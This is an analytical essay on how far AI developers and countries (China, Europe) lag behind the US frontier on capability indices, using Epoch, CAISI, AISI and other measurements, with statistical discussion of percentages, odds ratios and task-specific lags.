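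Differing growth in spending on computing power is also a reason to expect the slopes to differ. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's measured slope is slightly steeper than OpenAI's, but leaving out Claude Fable 5 reverses the order.

A sudden change at the frontier is a better test of delays between developers than a long period of steady improvement, and the best example so far is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's best score jumped by 7.6 points with o1-mini. DeepSeek's jumped by 6.6 points with R1 just over four months later, and Anthropic's jumped by 7.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly five and a half months after OpenAI's. These similar jumps at different dates fit a shared curve with delays.

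The scores fit a strict delay less well. If DeepSeek and Anthropic had simply followed OpenAI's path months later, they would have arrived at o1-mini's score of about 137. They arrived at 140 and 142, close to OpenAI's score by then. So both companies adopted the new method months late, but their capability lagged by less.

### Companies that fell behind

Meta was close to the frontier in July 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 and the record was 130.0. Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025 nearly seven months behind the frontier, and Meta then went a year without a better model in Epoch's data. The lag had grown to almost 19 months by April 2026, when Muse Spark raised Meta's best score by 19.5 points and cut the lag to 5.9 months.

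Meta's own trend would not have predicted Muse Spark's score. Meta gained 5.8 points a year from Llama 3.1-405B to Maverick, which points to a score of about 139 in April 2026, but Muse Spark scored 152.6. The frontier line gives 151.5, about a point too low, if Meta's next major model is assumed to trail the frontier by as much as Maverick did on release. This is the best argument for a shared curve in the company data. A developer that returns to serious competition can start from what the whole industry has learned, so its own earlier trend no longer predicts its progress.

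The argument doesn't work for every company. The same method predicts a score of 151 for Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, but the model scored 142.5. A fixed delay is a reasonable guess for a company that is still trying to compete at the frontier and has the means to do so, but Epoch's scores don't show in advance which companies those are.

xAI's lag has moved in both directions. Just after each release it was 5.4 months with Grok 3, 1.7 with Grok 4, 4.7 with Grok 4.20 and 7.8 with Grok 4.5, before Grok 4.6 brought it down to 7.0. Google DeepMind went from less than a month behind with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to more than six in August 2026. Every Gemini model in Epoch's data after February 2026 belongs to the smaller and cheaper Flash line, though, so this may reflect what Google chose to release more than what it was able to build.

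Counting the companies above a fixed score makes followers look closer than they are. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported in July that "the frontier went from two labs to six in six weeks". It was counting companies with a model that scored 51 or above on its Intelligence Index. The newcomers were Z.ai, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Meta and Moonshot. On Epoch's scale, the model that took Z.ai to that score was 8.6 months behind the frontier on release, and Meta's was 7.4 months behind.

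### Companies that disappear from the data

All of these comparisons leave out companies that gave up. Of the 16 organisations with models from 2023 in Epoch AI's table, nine have none from 2025 or 2026, including MosaicML, Baichuan, Stability AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The institute's Falcon-180B scored 111.7 in September 2023, when GPT-4 had already reached 126, and its last model in the table, from May 2024, scored 109.1. Some of the nine may have released later models that too few people tested, and several were making small models not meant to compete with GPT-4. Even so, slopes will look more similar in a study that starts with today's leading companies and works backwards than in one that starts with every company active in 2023.

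The table of slopes has the same bias, because a company needs at least five records of its own to appear in it. Mistral has set only two since January 2025, and the line between them rises 7.4 points a year, less than any slope in the table. scaling01 similarly warns that Moonshot and Z.ai may look fast partly because they are the companies whose risky bets worked out.

New companies distort the comparison in a different way. Thinking Machines first appears in Epoch's data in July 2026, with a model that scores 150, so it has no earlier scores from which to estimate a rate of improvement. It also didn't spend three years progressing through the lower scores that OpenAI had passed.

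### Finished models and released models

Release dates are a poor guide to when a company acquired a capability. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. scaling01 says it is uncertain whether that version was already as good as the one Anthropic launched. If it was, and if the estimate of 161 is right, Anthropic was 2.7 months ahead of the frontier line in late February. Its best released model, Claude Opus 4.6, was two and a half months behind the line. Counting finished models instead of released ones would therefore move Anthropic forward by about five months.

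A fair comparison would require knowing when each company finished its models, and outsiders rarely know this. If every company waited equally long to release its models, the delays would cancel out. scaling01 suspects that they don't, and that American companies' more thorough safety testing could add another month to their true lead over Chinese companies. This is a guess, but it shows how a difference in release policy can look like a difference in technical progress.

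The most detailed look inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to benchmark scores for unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data-visualisation site Globaia puts the rates at about 15 points a year before then and 29 since.

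Released models alone are much weaker evidence that the rate of progress has changed. On Epoch's scale, Anthropic's releases from November 2025 to June 2026 gained 18.5 points a year, or 14.3 without Claude Fable 5. The blogger thezvi makes the same point about METR's data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). The public models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but the internal models rule this out.

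Anthropic's fast progress may reflect a real speed-up or catching up with other companies. Globaia reports that including other companies' models lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and that METR sees two possible reasons. Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025, in which case part of its progress was catching up and 1.4 is more accurate. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. The lags support the first explanation for at least part of the gain. Anthropic was 4.7 months behind just after it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and slightly ahead with Claude Fable 5 ten months later. Outsiders can't check much more than this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

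Some of the hidden progress may already be reaching the public. Globaia lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with an ECI of 174 in November 2026, while extending Epoch's line from June gives about 168 for that month. The comparison is loose because Globaia's score comes from a newer edition of the index, in which GPT-4 scores 122 instead of 126. Taken at face value, this one score would raise Anthropic's slope since February 2025 from 15.5 points a year to about 18.

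## Do China and Europe follow the American trend with a delay?

A country's best score should move more smoothly than a single company's, because any developer in the country can raise it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete for the lead within China, so China is a better test of whether developers follow a common curve with a delay than most individual companies. According to Epoch AI, US developers have set every record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

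With a range that wide, the direction of the trend depends on the dates one compares. In the edition of Epoch's index that ends in December 2025, Alibaba's best reasoning model scored 145.3 in July of that year. The Chinese flagships of the next five months, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, all scored between 144.6 and 145.3. The US record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August to 154 with Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the gap grew from 4.7 points to 8.7. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the gap was down to 5.2 points. China lost ground between August and December but regained most of it by July, so the gap barely changed over the whole period.

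### CAISI's separate lines

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that the model, the most capable Chinese one it had tested up to then, was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI runs the tests itself, on servers it controls, and gives all models the same token budgets and software for multi-step tasks. The DeepSeek evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then fits the Rasch model to individual tasks and gives each domain equal weight, whereas Epoch's index uses whole benchmarks. CAISI reports the result on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving any given task by ten.

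To compare countries, CAISI fits a separate straight line to each. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model counts towards its country's line if it beat every earlier model from that country, starting with o1. Separate lines are a good choice, since a single shared slope would assume in advance that China moves at the American pace. They also need a lot of data. CAISI draws a 95% Working–Hotelling band around each line, which is the region that contains every plausible straight line through the points. Its half-width at date t is

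√(2F) × SE(t)

where SE(t) is the standard error of the fitted line and F is the 95% point of an F-distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom, for n models. With ten record-setting models the band extends 3.0 standard errors either side of the line, and with five it extends 4.4. A country with only a few record-setters can therefore have a best-fit line that looks clearly flatter than the American one while a parallel line remains plausible.

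CAISI's July assessment matched GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That six-month lag is shorter than the eight months in the DeepSeek evaluation, but China may not have gained two months, because CAISI changed the tests in between. The July results leave out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 46% to 79%. CAISI published scores for both Chinese models on eight tests, and on seven of them the models are within about two points of each other. On the eighth, a cyber test, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score at 32% from partial results. Some of the small differences could still matter, because scores on several of these tests are close to the maximum, where one or two points can be a large change in the odds of a correct answer.

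### Gaps in per cent

Other well-known figures express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look almost trivial. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index says that the performance gap between the US and China has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have swapped the lead several times since early 2025. It puts the US lead on the voting site Arena at 2.7% in March 2026. Anthropic's top rating that month was 1,503, so 2.7% is about 40 points.

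A percentage lead in Arena ratings means very little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, its predicted win rates would stay the same, but the US lead reported by Stanford would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. A lead in points is meaningful, because a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of votes against the other model, which is a small but real advantage. CAISI's scale has no natural zero either, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's 37% deficit to GPT-5.5 on that scale (800 points against 1,260) is not comparable with Stanford's 2.7%.

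Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, estimates the gap between US and Chinese AI using LiveBench, a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives an estimate of 3% for October, when DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) adds the estimate of 6% for June and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before.

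LiveBench does have a meaningful zero, but it also has a ceiling, which can shrink the gap between two countries' scores even if the time lag between them stays the same. The table illustrates this with two imaginary countries on a single benchmark. Both gain 14 ECI points a year, and one is always seven months behind the other. Their scores come from Epoch's formula, with a slope of 0.1 and a starting score of 50% for the leader.

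| Years from the start | Leader | Follower | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 16 |
| 2 | 94% | 88% | 6 |
| 3 | 99% | 97% | 2 |

On this benchmark alone, the gap in scores would almost disappear in three years, even though the follower's delay never shrank. A new, harder test would then show the gap again, which could make it look as if the follower had suddenly fallen behind.

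The ceiling probably doesn't explain all of Bloomberg Intelligence's figures. A drop from 15% to 3% within nine months is faster than anything in the table, and the leading score on LiveBench was still only 83.4. Chinese models did catch up on that test, but the result depends on one strong model, and only three of the top 15 were Chinese.

### Six percentage points, or fourteen times the odds

In CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same two models can look both close together and far apart. The last column compares their odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The table leaves out three mathematics tests because both models scored at least 96% on them.

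| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 32% | 39 | 5.2 |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 44% | 34 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 74% | 7 | 1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.7 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 74% | 5 | 1.3 |

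On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scores 96% and DeepSeek scores 90%. DeepSeek therefore makes two and a half times as many mistakes, although the scores look close.

CAISI's overall scores put the models much further apart. The difference between 1,260 and 800 is 460 points, which multiplies the odds of solving a given task by

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

Allowing for CAISI's margin of 28 points on each score, the factor is between about 11 and 18.

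The overall ratio is 14, even though no row of the table goes above 5.2, because the 14 applies to each single task, while the scores in the table are averages over easy and hard tasks. Suppose the weaker model solves 90% of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 10% in the hard half, for an average of 50%. A model with 14 times the odds on every task solves 99% of the easy half and 61% of the hard half, for an average of 80%. The ratio of odds between the two averages is only 4, close to what CAISI measured on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Averages therefore understate differences between models even on tests where neither model scores close to the maximum.

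The table also suggests that the choice of test affects how DeepSeek compares with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, but 44% on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on both. A ceiling on SWE-bench Verified can't explain the difference, because GPT-5.5's scores are so similar and Claude Mythos Preview later reached 90% on that test.

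This pattern is not peculiar to China. OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile as DeepSeek's, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. One possible explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests, but the pattern may simply arise when a somewhat weaker model, from any country, takes tests for which the whole industry has prepared.

Developers' own reports make followers look even closer. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old when CAISI tested V4 Pro. That would put it two months behind, while CAISI's estimate is eight. DeepSeek's figures could still be right, since the two used different sets of benchmarks, and CAISI did reproduce its result on GPQA-Diamond. But DeepSeek's report has no results for the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed most. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's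 coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% scored by the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Inflated scores are a separate problem, which affects both Chinese and American companies. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compares 194 scores reported by developers with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), with no significant difference between the two countries. That is as large as most percentage estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. SPAR's own estimates of the gap range from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on which of three measures it uses. Comparing Chinese companies' reported scores with independent tests of American models could therefore hide a real gap.

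### Widening, steady or closing

In the spring of 2026, respectable sources disagreed about the gap between American and Chinese AI. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that it was closing, while CAISI's chart showed it widening. The Decoder disputed CAISI's chart in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, arguing that the gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index had stayed roughly constant. It called that index independent and said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

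It is understandable to suspect CAISI of bias, since a US government agency has an interest in showing American models ahead. CAISI doesn't address the charge directly, but its report on DeepSeek answers part of it. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to rule out a badly configured model. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests; scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

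These steps are a good defence against the charge of sabotaging a model or picking results after the fact, but they don't justify the choice of tests. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and another agency might reasonably have given abstract reasoning less than a fifth of the total weight. An earlier CAISI evaluation shows how much such choices matter. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which was less than three months older. The two models are 6.5 points apart on Epoch's scores, equal to more than five months of frontier progress.

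Epoch's index is the best available check on whether politics distorted the eight-month figure, and it shows no sign of distortion. On Epoch's scores, DeepSeek was 9.2 months behind the frontier line just after its April release, slightly more than CAISI found. CAISI's evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than its evidence for the lag, because showing a widening gap also requires estimating two rates of progress, and CAISI's next assessment found a shorter lag.

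Artificial Analysis revises its index, which weakens it in a different way as a record of trends. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which notes that Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime. Moonshot's models presumably hadn't got ten points worse, so a chart combining old and new scores would show a false decline.

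Epoch avoids this by re-estimating old models whenever the tests change, although its past estimates then shift slightly with each edition. Ranks can't replace these estimates, because when many companies are bunched near the top, a model can fall several places even if the lag hardly changes. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

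### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. They count the months since the US frontier was where China is now. The forward-looking lag is the time China will take to reach the level the United States has just reached. It matters more for policy because it measures how long an American advantage will last, but estimating it requires a forecast.

Under a strict common curve with a delay, the two lags are equal. If the countries have different slopes, they are not. With a gap of G points, an American slope of b_US and a Chinese slope of b_CN,

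backward-looking lag = G / b_US
forward-looking lag = G / b_CN

For example, if the United States leads China by 7 points and gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is six months, because the United States was at China's current level six months ago. If China gains only 10 points a year, it will need more than eight months to reach the current US level.

In a July 2026 essay, scaling01 estimated both lags for Kimi K3, an unusually complete test of the idea. scaling01 measured the backward-looking lag in two ways. The first was to find the American record-holders that scored just above and just below Kimi K3 and count the months since each came out. The second was to fit a curve to each country's records and measure the distance between the curves. The results depend heavily on which index is used.

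| Measure of Kimi K3's lag | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Months since the neighbouring US models | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Months between the fitted curves | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| When China overtakes the United States | Late 2027 | Never, on current trends |

The forward-looking lag uses Claude Mythos Preview as its target, which came out on 7 April 2026 and has an estimated ECI of 161. China's trend line reaches that level on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the release, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The individual lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it sooner, after 8.6 and 8.8 months.

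The 11-month delay is much longer than the six-month one partly because it is measured against Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the American trend. Epoch's frontier line doesn't reach 161 until mid-May 2026, so choosing an unusually strong model accounts for more than a month of the 11. The rest comes from the Chinese line being flatter than the American one, which is also why the two lines never cross.

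Epoch's later, higher score for Kimi K3 shortens the backward-looking lag by about a month and a half. It would also make the Chinese line steeper, since Kimi K3 is the last point on it.

The ceiling on the Artificial Analysis index could explain why China would overtake on one index and not on the other, because scores can't go above 100 and the leader gets there first. scaling01 tested this by applying the logit transformation, which converts scores into log-odds and stretches out the top of the scale. Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of progress than the American companies.

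The tests themselves may also favour followers. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 thinks followers find these easiest to practise for. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3 has a similar emphasis, with 24 on agents and images and none on advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The essay also mentions distillation, a lucky period and the advantage of seeing what works for the leader, and concludes that all of these probably contribute.

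The crossing dates deserve little trust on either index. Two straight lines meet after

T = G / (b_CN − b_US)

years, and when the slopes are similar, the denominator is close to zero. Kimi K3 was about 6 points behind Epoch's frontier line on release. Moonshot's slope since January 2025 is 15.5 points a year against 14 for the frontier, so its line would catch up in four years. Leaving out a single Moonshot model can raise the slope to 16.3, which brings the date forward to two years and seven months, or lower it to 13.3, in which case Moonshot never catches up. The same instability affects scaling01's results for Artificial Analysis, where the national curves cross in late 2027 but Moonshot's curve passes Anthropic's as early as February.

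State of AI, a yearly review of the field, avoids the problem by predicting an event: a Chinese company will take first place on a major general leaderboard, such as Arena's or Artificial Analysis's, and keep it through routine updates. First place in a narrow category doesn't count, which rules out Kimi K3's win on Arena's list for website coding. This prediction is easier to check than a crossing of trend lines, but it's a weaker claim, because a follower that is five months behind on average can briefly take first place with a good, well-timed release.

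### The position at the end of 2026

The reported gap between American and Chinese models widened in the autumn. On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3%. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the revised Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, or 28% less. New American releases and the new scoring method both contributed, but the published scores don't show how much of the change came from each.

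Estimates of the gap in months varied much less than the percentages, which ranged from 3% to 28%. Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. All three estimates are close to Epoch's long-run average of seven months, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk relies on Epoch's work and 80,000 Hours may do so too.

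ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag because American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, which would bring it to eight or nine months. This is one writer's estimate, but scaling01 also guesses that the lag should be longer, by one month.

The forward-looking lag also seems to be turning out longer than seven months. Moonshot's updated trend line reached Mythos Preview's level in early November, but late in the year, when Mythos Preview was more than seven months old, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent only "within months".

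Several Chinese releases may also be delayed. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Reuters, says that Z.ai may postpone GLM-5.5 from the end of 2026 to at least the first quarter of 2027, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 could be delayed until the middle of 2027. The reported causes are tighter American rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation.

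Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as competitive as the last. If a company releases a flagship every k months, and each is L months behind the frontier at release, its lag grows from L to L + k before the next release and averages L + k/2. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so k was six months and, with L at about five months, the average lag was about eight. If k doubles to a year, as Moonshot reportedly fears, the average rises to about 11 months and the maximum to about 17. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro reduce the effect, and for China as a whole, releases by Alibaba and DeepSeek can fill the gaps between Moonshot's.

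Tom's Hardware suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months. It starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, but that estimate measures how far open-weight models from any country trail the frontier. (Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at four months since January 2026.) China's lag is already six or seven months, so nine would be a smaller change than the article implies, and well within the range since 2023.

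On this evidence, China follows the American trend with a delay, but the length of the delay varies. Seven months is a sensible default for a forecast, with an error of several months in either direction. There is no good evidence yet that the delay is steadily shrinking or growing, though the postponed releases are a reason to expect a longer one in 2027. The forecast also assumes that American progress continues. Much of China's progress comes from following the United States closely, and ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would otherwise be 13 to 14 months.

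### Europe

No comparable estimate exists for Europe because there is almost no data to fit a line to. Mistral is the only developer based in the European Union that regularly appears in comparisons of leading models, and it has beaten its own best ECI score only twice since January 2025. scaling01 leaves Europe out of the analysis, arguing that the region has the money and talent to compete but has shown no serious interest in doing so.

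A straight line always fits two points exactly, so two points can't show how well a line describes the trend. In CAISI's formula, n − 2 is then zero and the confidence band is undefined. Uncertainty about the scores is enough to make the slope meaningless. Epoch's older table gives Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, a score of 134.9, with a 90% interval from 124.9 to 136.5. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 about a year later. Depending on where in that interval the first score lies, Mistral gained between 6 and nearly 18 points a year. That range includes both the American rate of 14 and rates less than half as fast.

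Europe's lag is easier to describe than its slope. OpenAI's o1-mini beat Mistral Medium 3's score nearly eight months before Mistral Medium 3 was released. The delay was about 16 months for Mistral Medium 3.5, since o1 had already reached 142.7 in December 2024. Both delays reflect one company's release history, so they don't show that Europe as a whole is falling steadily behind. A decent model from a second European developer could immediately halve the lag.

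Having so few developers is itself a disadvantage, because the best of ten scores is usually higher than a single score. Even if developers everywhere followed the same trend, with a 3-point scatter around it, a region with one developer would on average be 4.6 points, or four months, behind a region with ten. The effect is negligible between the United States and China. According to Caixin Global (2026), the AI Index counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. Under the same assumptions, the best of 50 would on average beat the best of 30 by only 0.6 points, or about two weeks.

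Europe's position also depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as European. The company has its headquarters in London and an American owner, and Epoch lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom. If its models count as British, Europe held the world record in spring 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and again that November with Gemini 3 Pro. Europe's lag in August 2026 would then have been 6.2 months, shorter than DeepSeek's. If they count as American, Europe's best developer was Mistral, and the lag was 18.6 months.

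## Is the delay the same for every kind of task?

Most estimates of how far a developer or country lags come from scores averaged over many tests, which can hide large differences between tasks. A company might be two months behind in coding and a year behind in something else. Under Epoch's formula, two models with the same capability should do equally well on every test, so a follower that matches the frontier of five months ago overall should also match it in mathematics, coding and hacking. Measuring the lag on each task therefore directly tests the assumption that one number is enough to describe a model's capability.

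### How much one number explains

A single number explains 71% of the variation in Ho and colleagues' data, but this is weaker support than it seems. The data run from weak old models to strong new ones, and nearly every skill improved over that period, so any two skills will rise together.

Suppose developers release models evenly over three years, during which coding and image skills both rise by 14 points a year. Each model's two skills also vary around the trend independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The trend contributes a variance of 42²/12 = 147 and the individual differences contribute 9, so the correlation between the skills is

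147 / (147 + 9) ≈ 0.94

A single dimension then accounts for 97% of the variation across three years of models. But among models of the same age the two skills are unrelated. The difference between them has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, or more than three and a half months of progress, so an estimate based on that dimension can be off by months for a particular skill.

To capture the rest, a statistician can give each model a second number, S_m, for its speciality:

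score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b) + γ_b S_m)

Here γ_b is positive for benchmarks where the speciality raises scores and negative for those where it lowers them. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did so on a benchmark with images. S_m would therefore probably differ between companies partly because they train for different things, and a follower has no particular reason to choose the leader's speciality.

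Zhou and colleagues divided ability much more finely with ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated how much each question demands of 18 kinds of knowledge and skill, assigning levels from 0 to 5. A model's level on one dimension is roughly the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, if the question is no harder on any other dimension. Across the 21 models profiled this way, the record levels rise in nearly straight lines over time in all ten groups of dimensions except attention and scanning. The volume dimension is roughly the logarithm of the time a person would need, so its straight line is further evidence that time horizons have grown exponentially.

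These results support drawing a separate trend line for each skill at the frontier. They don't show that followers are equally late on every skill, because each line is drawn only through the record-setting models. The sample also has no Claude models and no tasks that involve images or tools. The best models have passed level 5, and scores above that level are extrapolated.

ADeLe offers one reason to expect the lag to differ between tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning improves a lot with training in step-by-step reasoning. A developer that copies the training method but can't afford an equally large model should therefore catch up sooner in reasoning than in knowledge.

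### Open-weight models, task by task

The best evidence about followers concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Most of the leading ones are Chinese. Several institutions have compared open-weight models with closed models, which users can access only through the developer or its partners.

On the general ECI, Epoch AI puts the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months and the average gap at 8 points. At a steady 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Some of the discrepancy may arise because the frontier moves in jumps, and the first model to pass a given level usually overshoots it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro had jumped past that level to 153.5.

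Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also counts back to the first closed model that was at least as good, using an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. He found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December.

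*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test of AI models' hacking skills. The first has 70 short tasks, each on a specific skill such as reverse engineering, with five attempts per task. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a long attack step by step. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

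CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by six months overall but by less on cyber tasks. It judged the model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

Epoch AI's cyber index suggests the opposite. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct an exploit, a working attack that uses a software flaw. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The research firm Lyptus applied METR's time-horizon method to 291 cyber tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

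Lags outside cybersecurity vary just as much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a spatial reasoning test based on 60 photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, that estimated a lag of 4.4 months on METR's time horizons. Mozilla also cited Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding benchmark, where GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, which had been released only two months earlier.

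| Kind of task | Source | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General (ECI) | Epoch AI | Best of January to May 2026 | 4 |
| General | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Coding (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.2 | About 2 |
| Software time horizon | Tom's Hardware | Trend to September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Cyber, short tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Cyber, long attacks | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
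| Cyber | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Cyber time horizon | The Decoder | Trend to early 2026 | 5.7 |
| Cyber, mostly exploits | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | Epoch AI | Best of September 2026 | About 7 |

GLM-5.2's lag alone ranges from two months to almost seven, so the delay clearly varies by task. But the table doesn't show that open-weight models are generally further behind in cyber than in everything else. Estimates of the cyber lag range from four to seven months, and so do estimates of the general lag if Epoch's 8 points are converted to months at the usual rate.

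Some press reports have blurred the distinction between cyber and overall capability. Tom's Hardware presented Epoch's cyber result as a six-to-seven-month "gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure covers only cyber, so it should not be grouped with the 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk estimates of the overall lag between China and the United States. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) put a general headline on AISI's cyber results, although its first sentence did mention cyber. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results.

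### What an average lag measures

If an index is a weighted average of tasks, its lag is also a weighted average, but with different weights. Let w_k be the weight of task k, b_k the frontier's speed on it, and d_k the follower's lag. When every trend is straight, the follower's lag on the whole index is

L = Σ w_k b_k d_k / Σ w_k b_k

The lag on a combined index gives more weight to tasks on which the frontier moves quickly. Suppose half of an index is coding, where the frontier gains 20 points a year and the follower is two months late, and the other half is a skill where the frontier gains 10 points a year and the follower is eight months late. The average of the two lags is five months, but the lag on the index is four months. If progress in coding sped up, the index lag would shrink further, even if the follower's lag on each task stayed the same.

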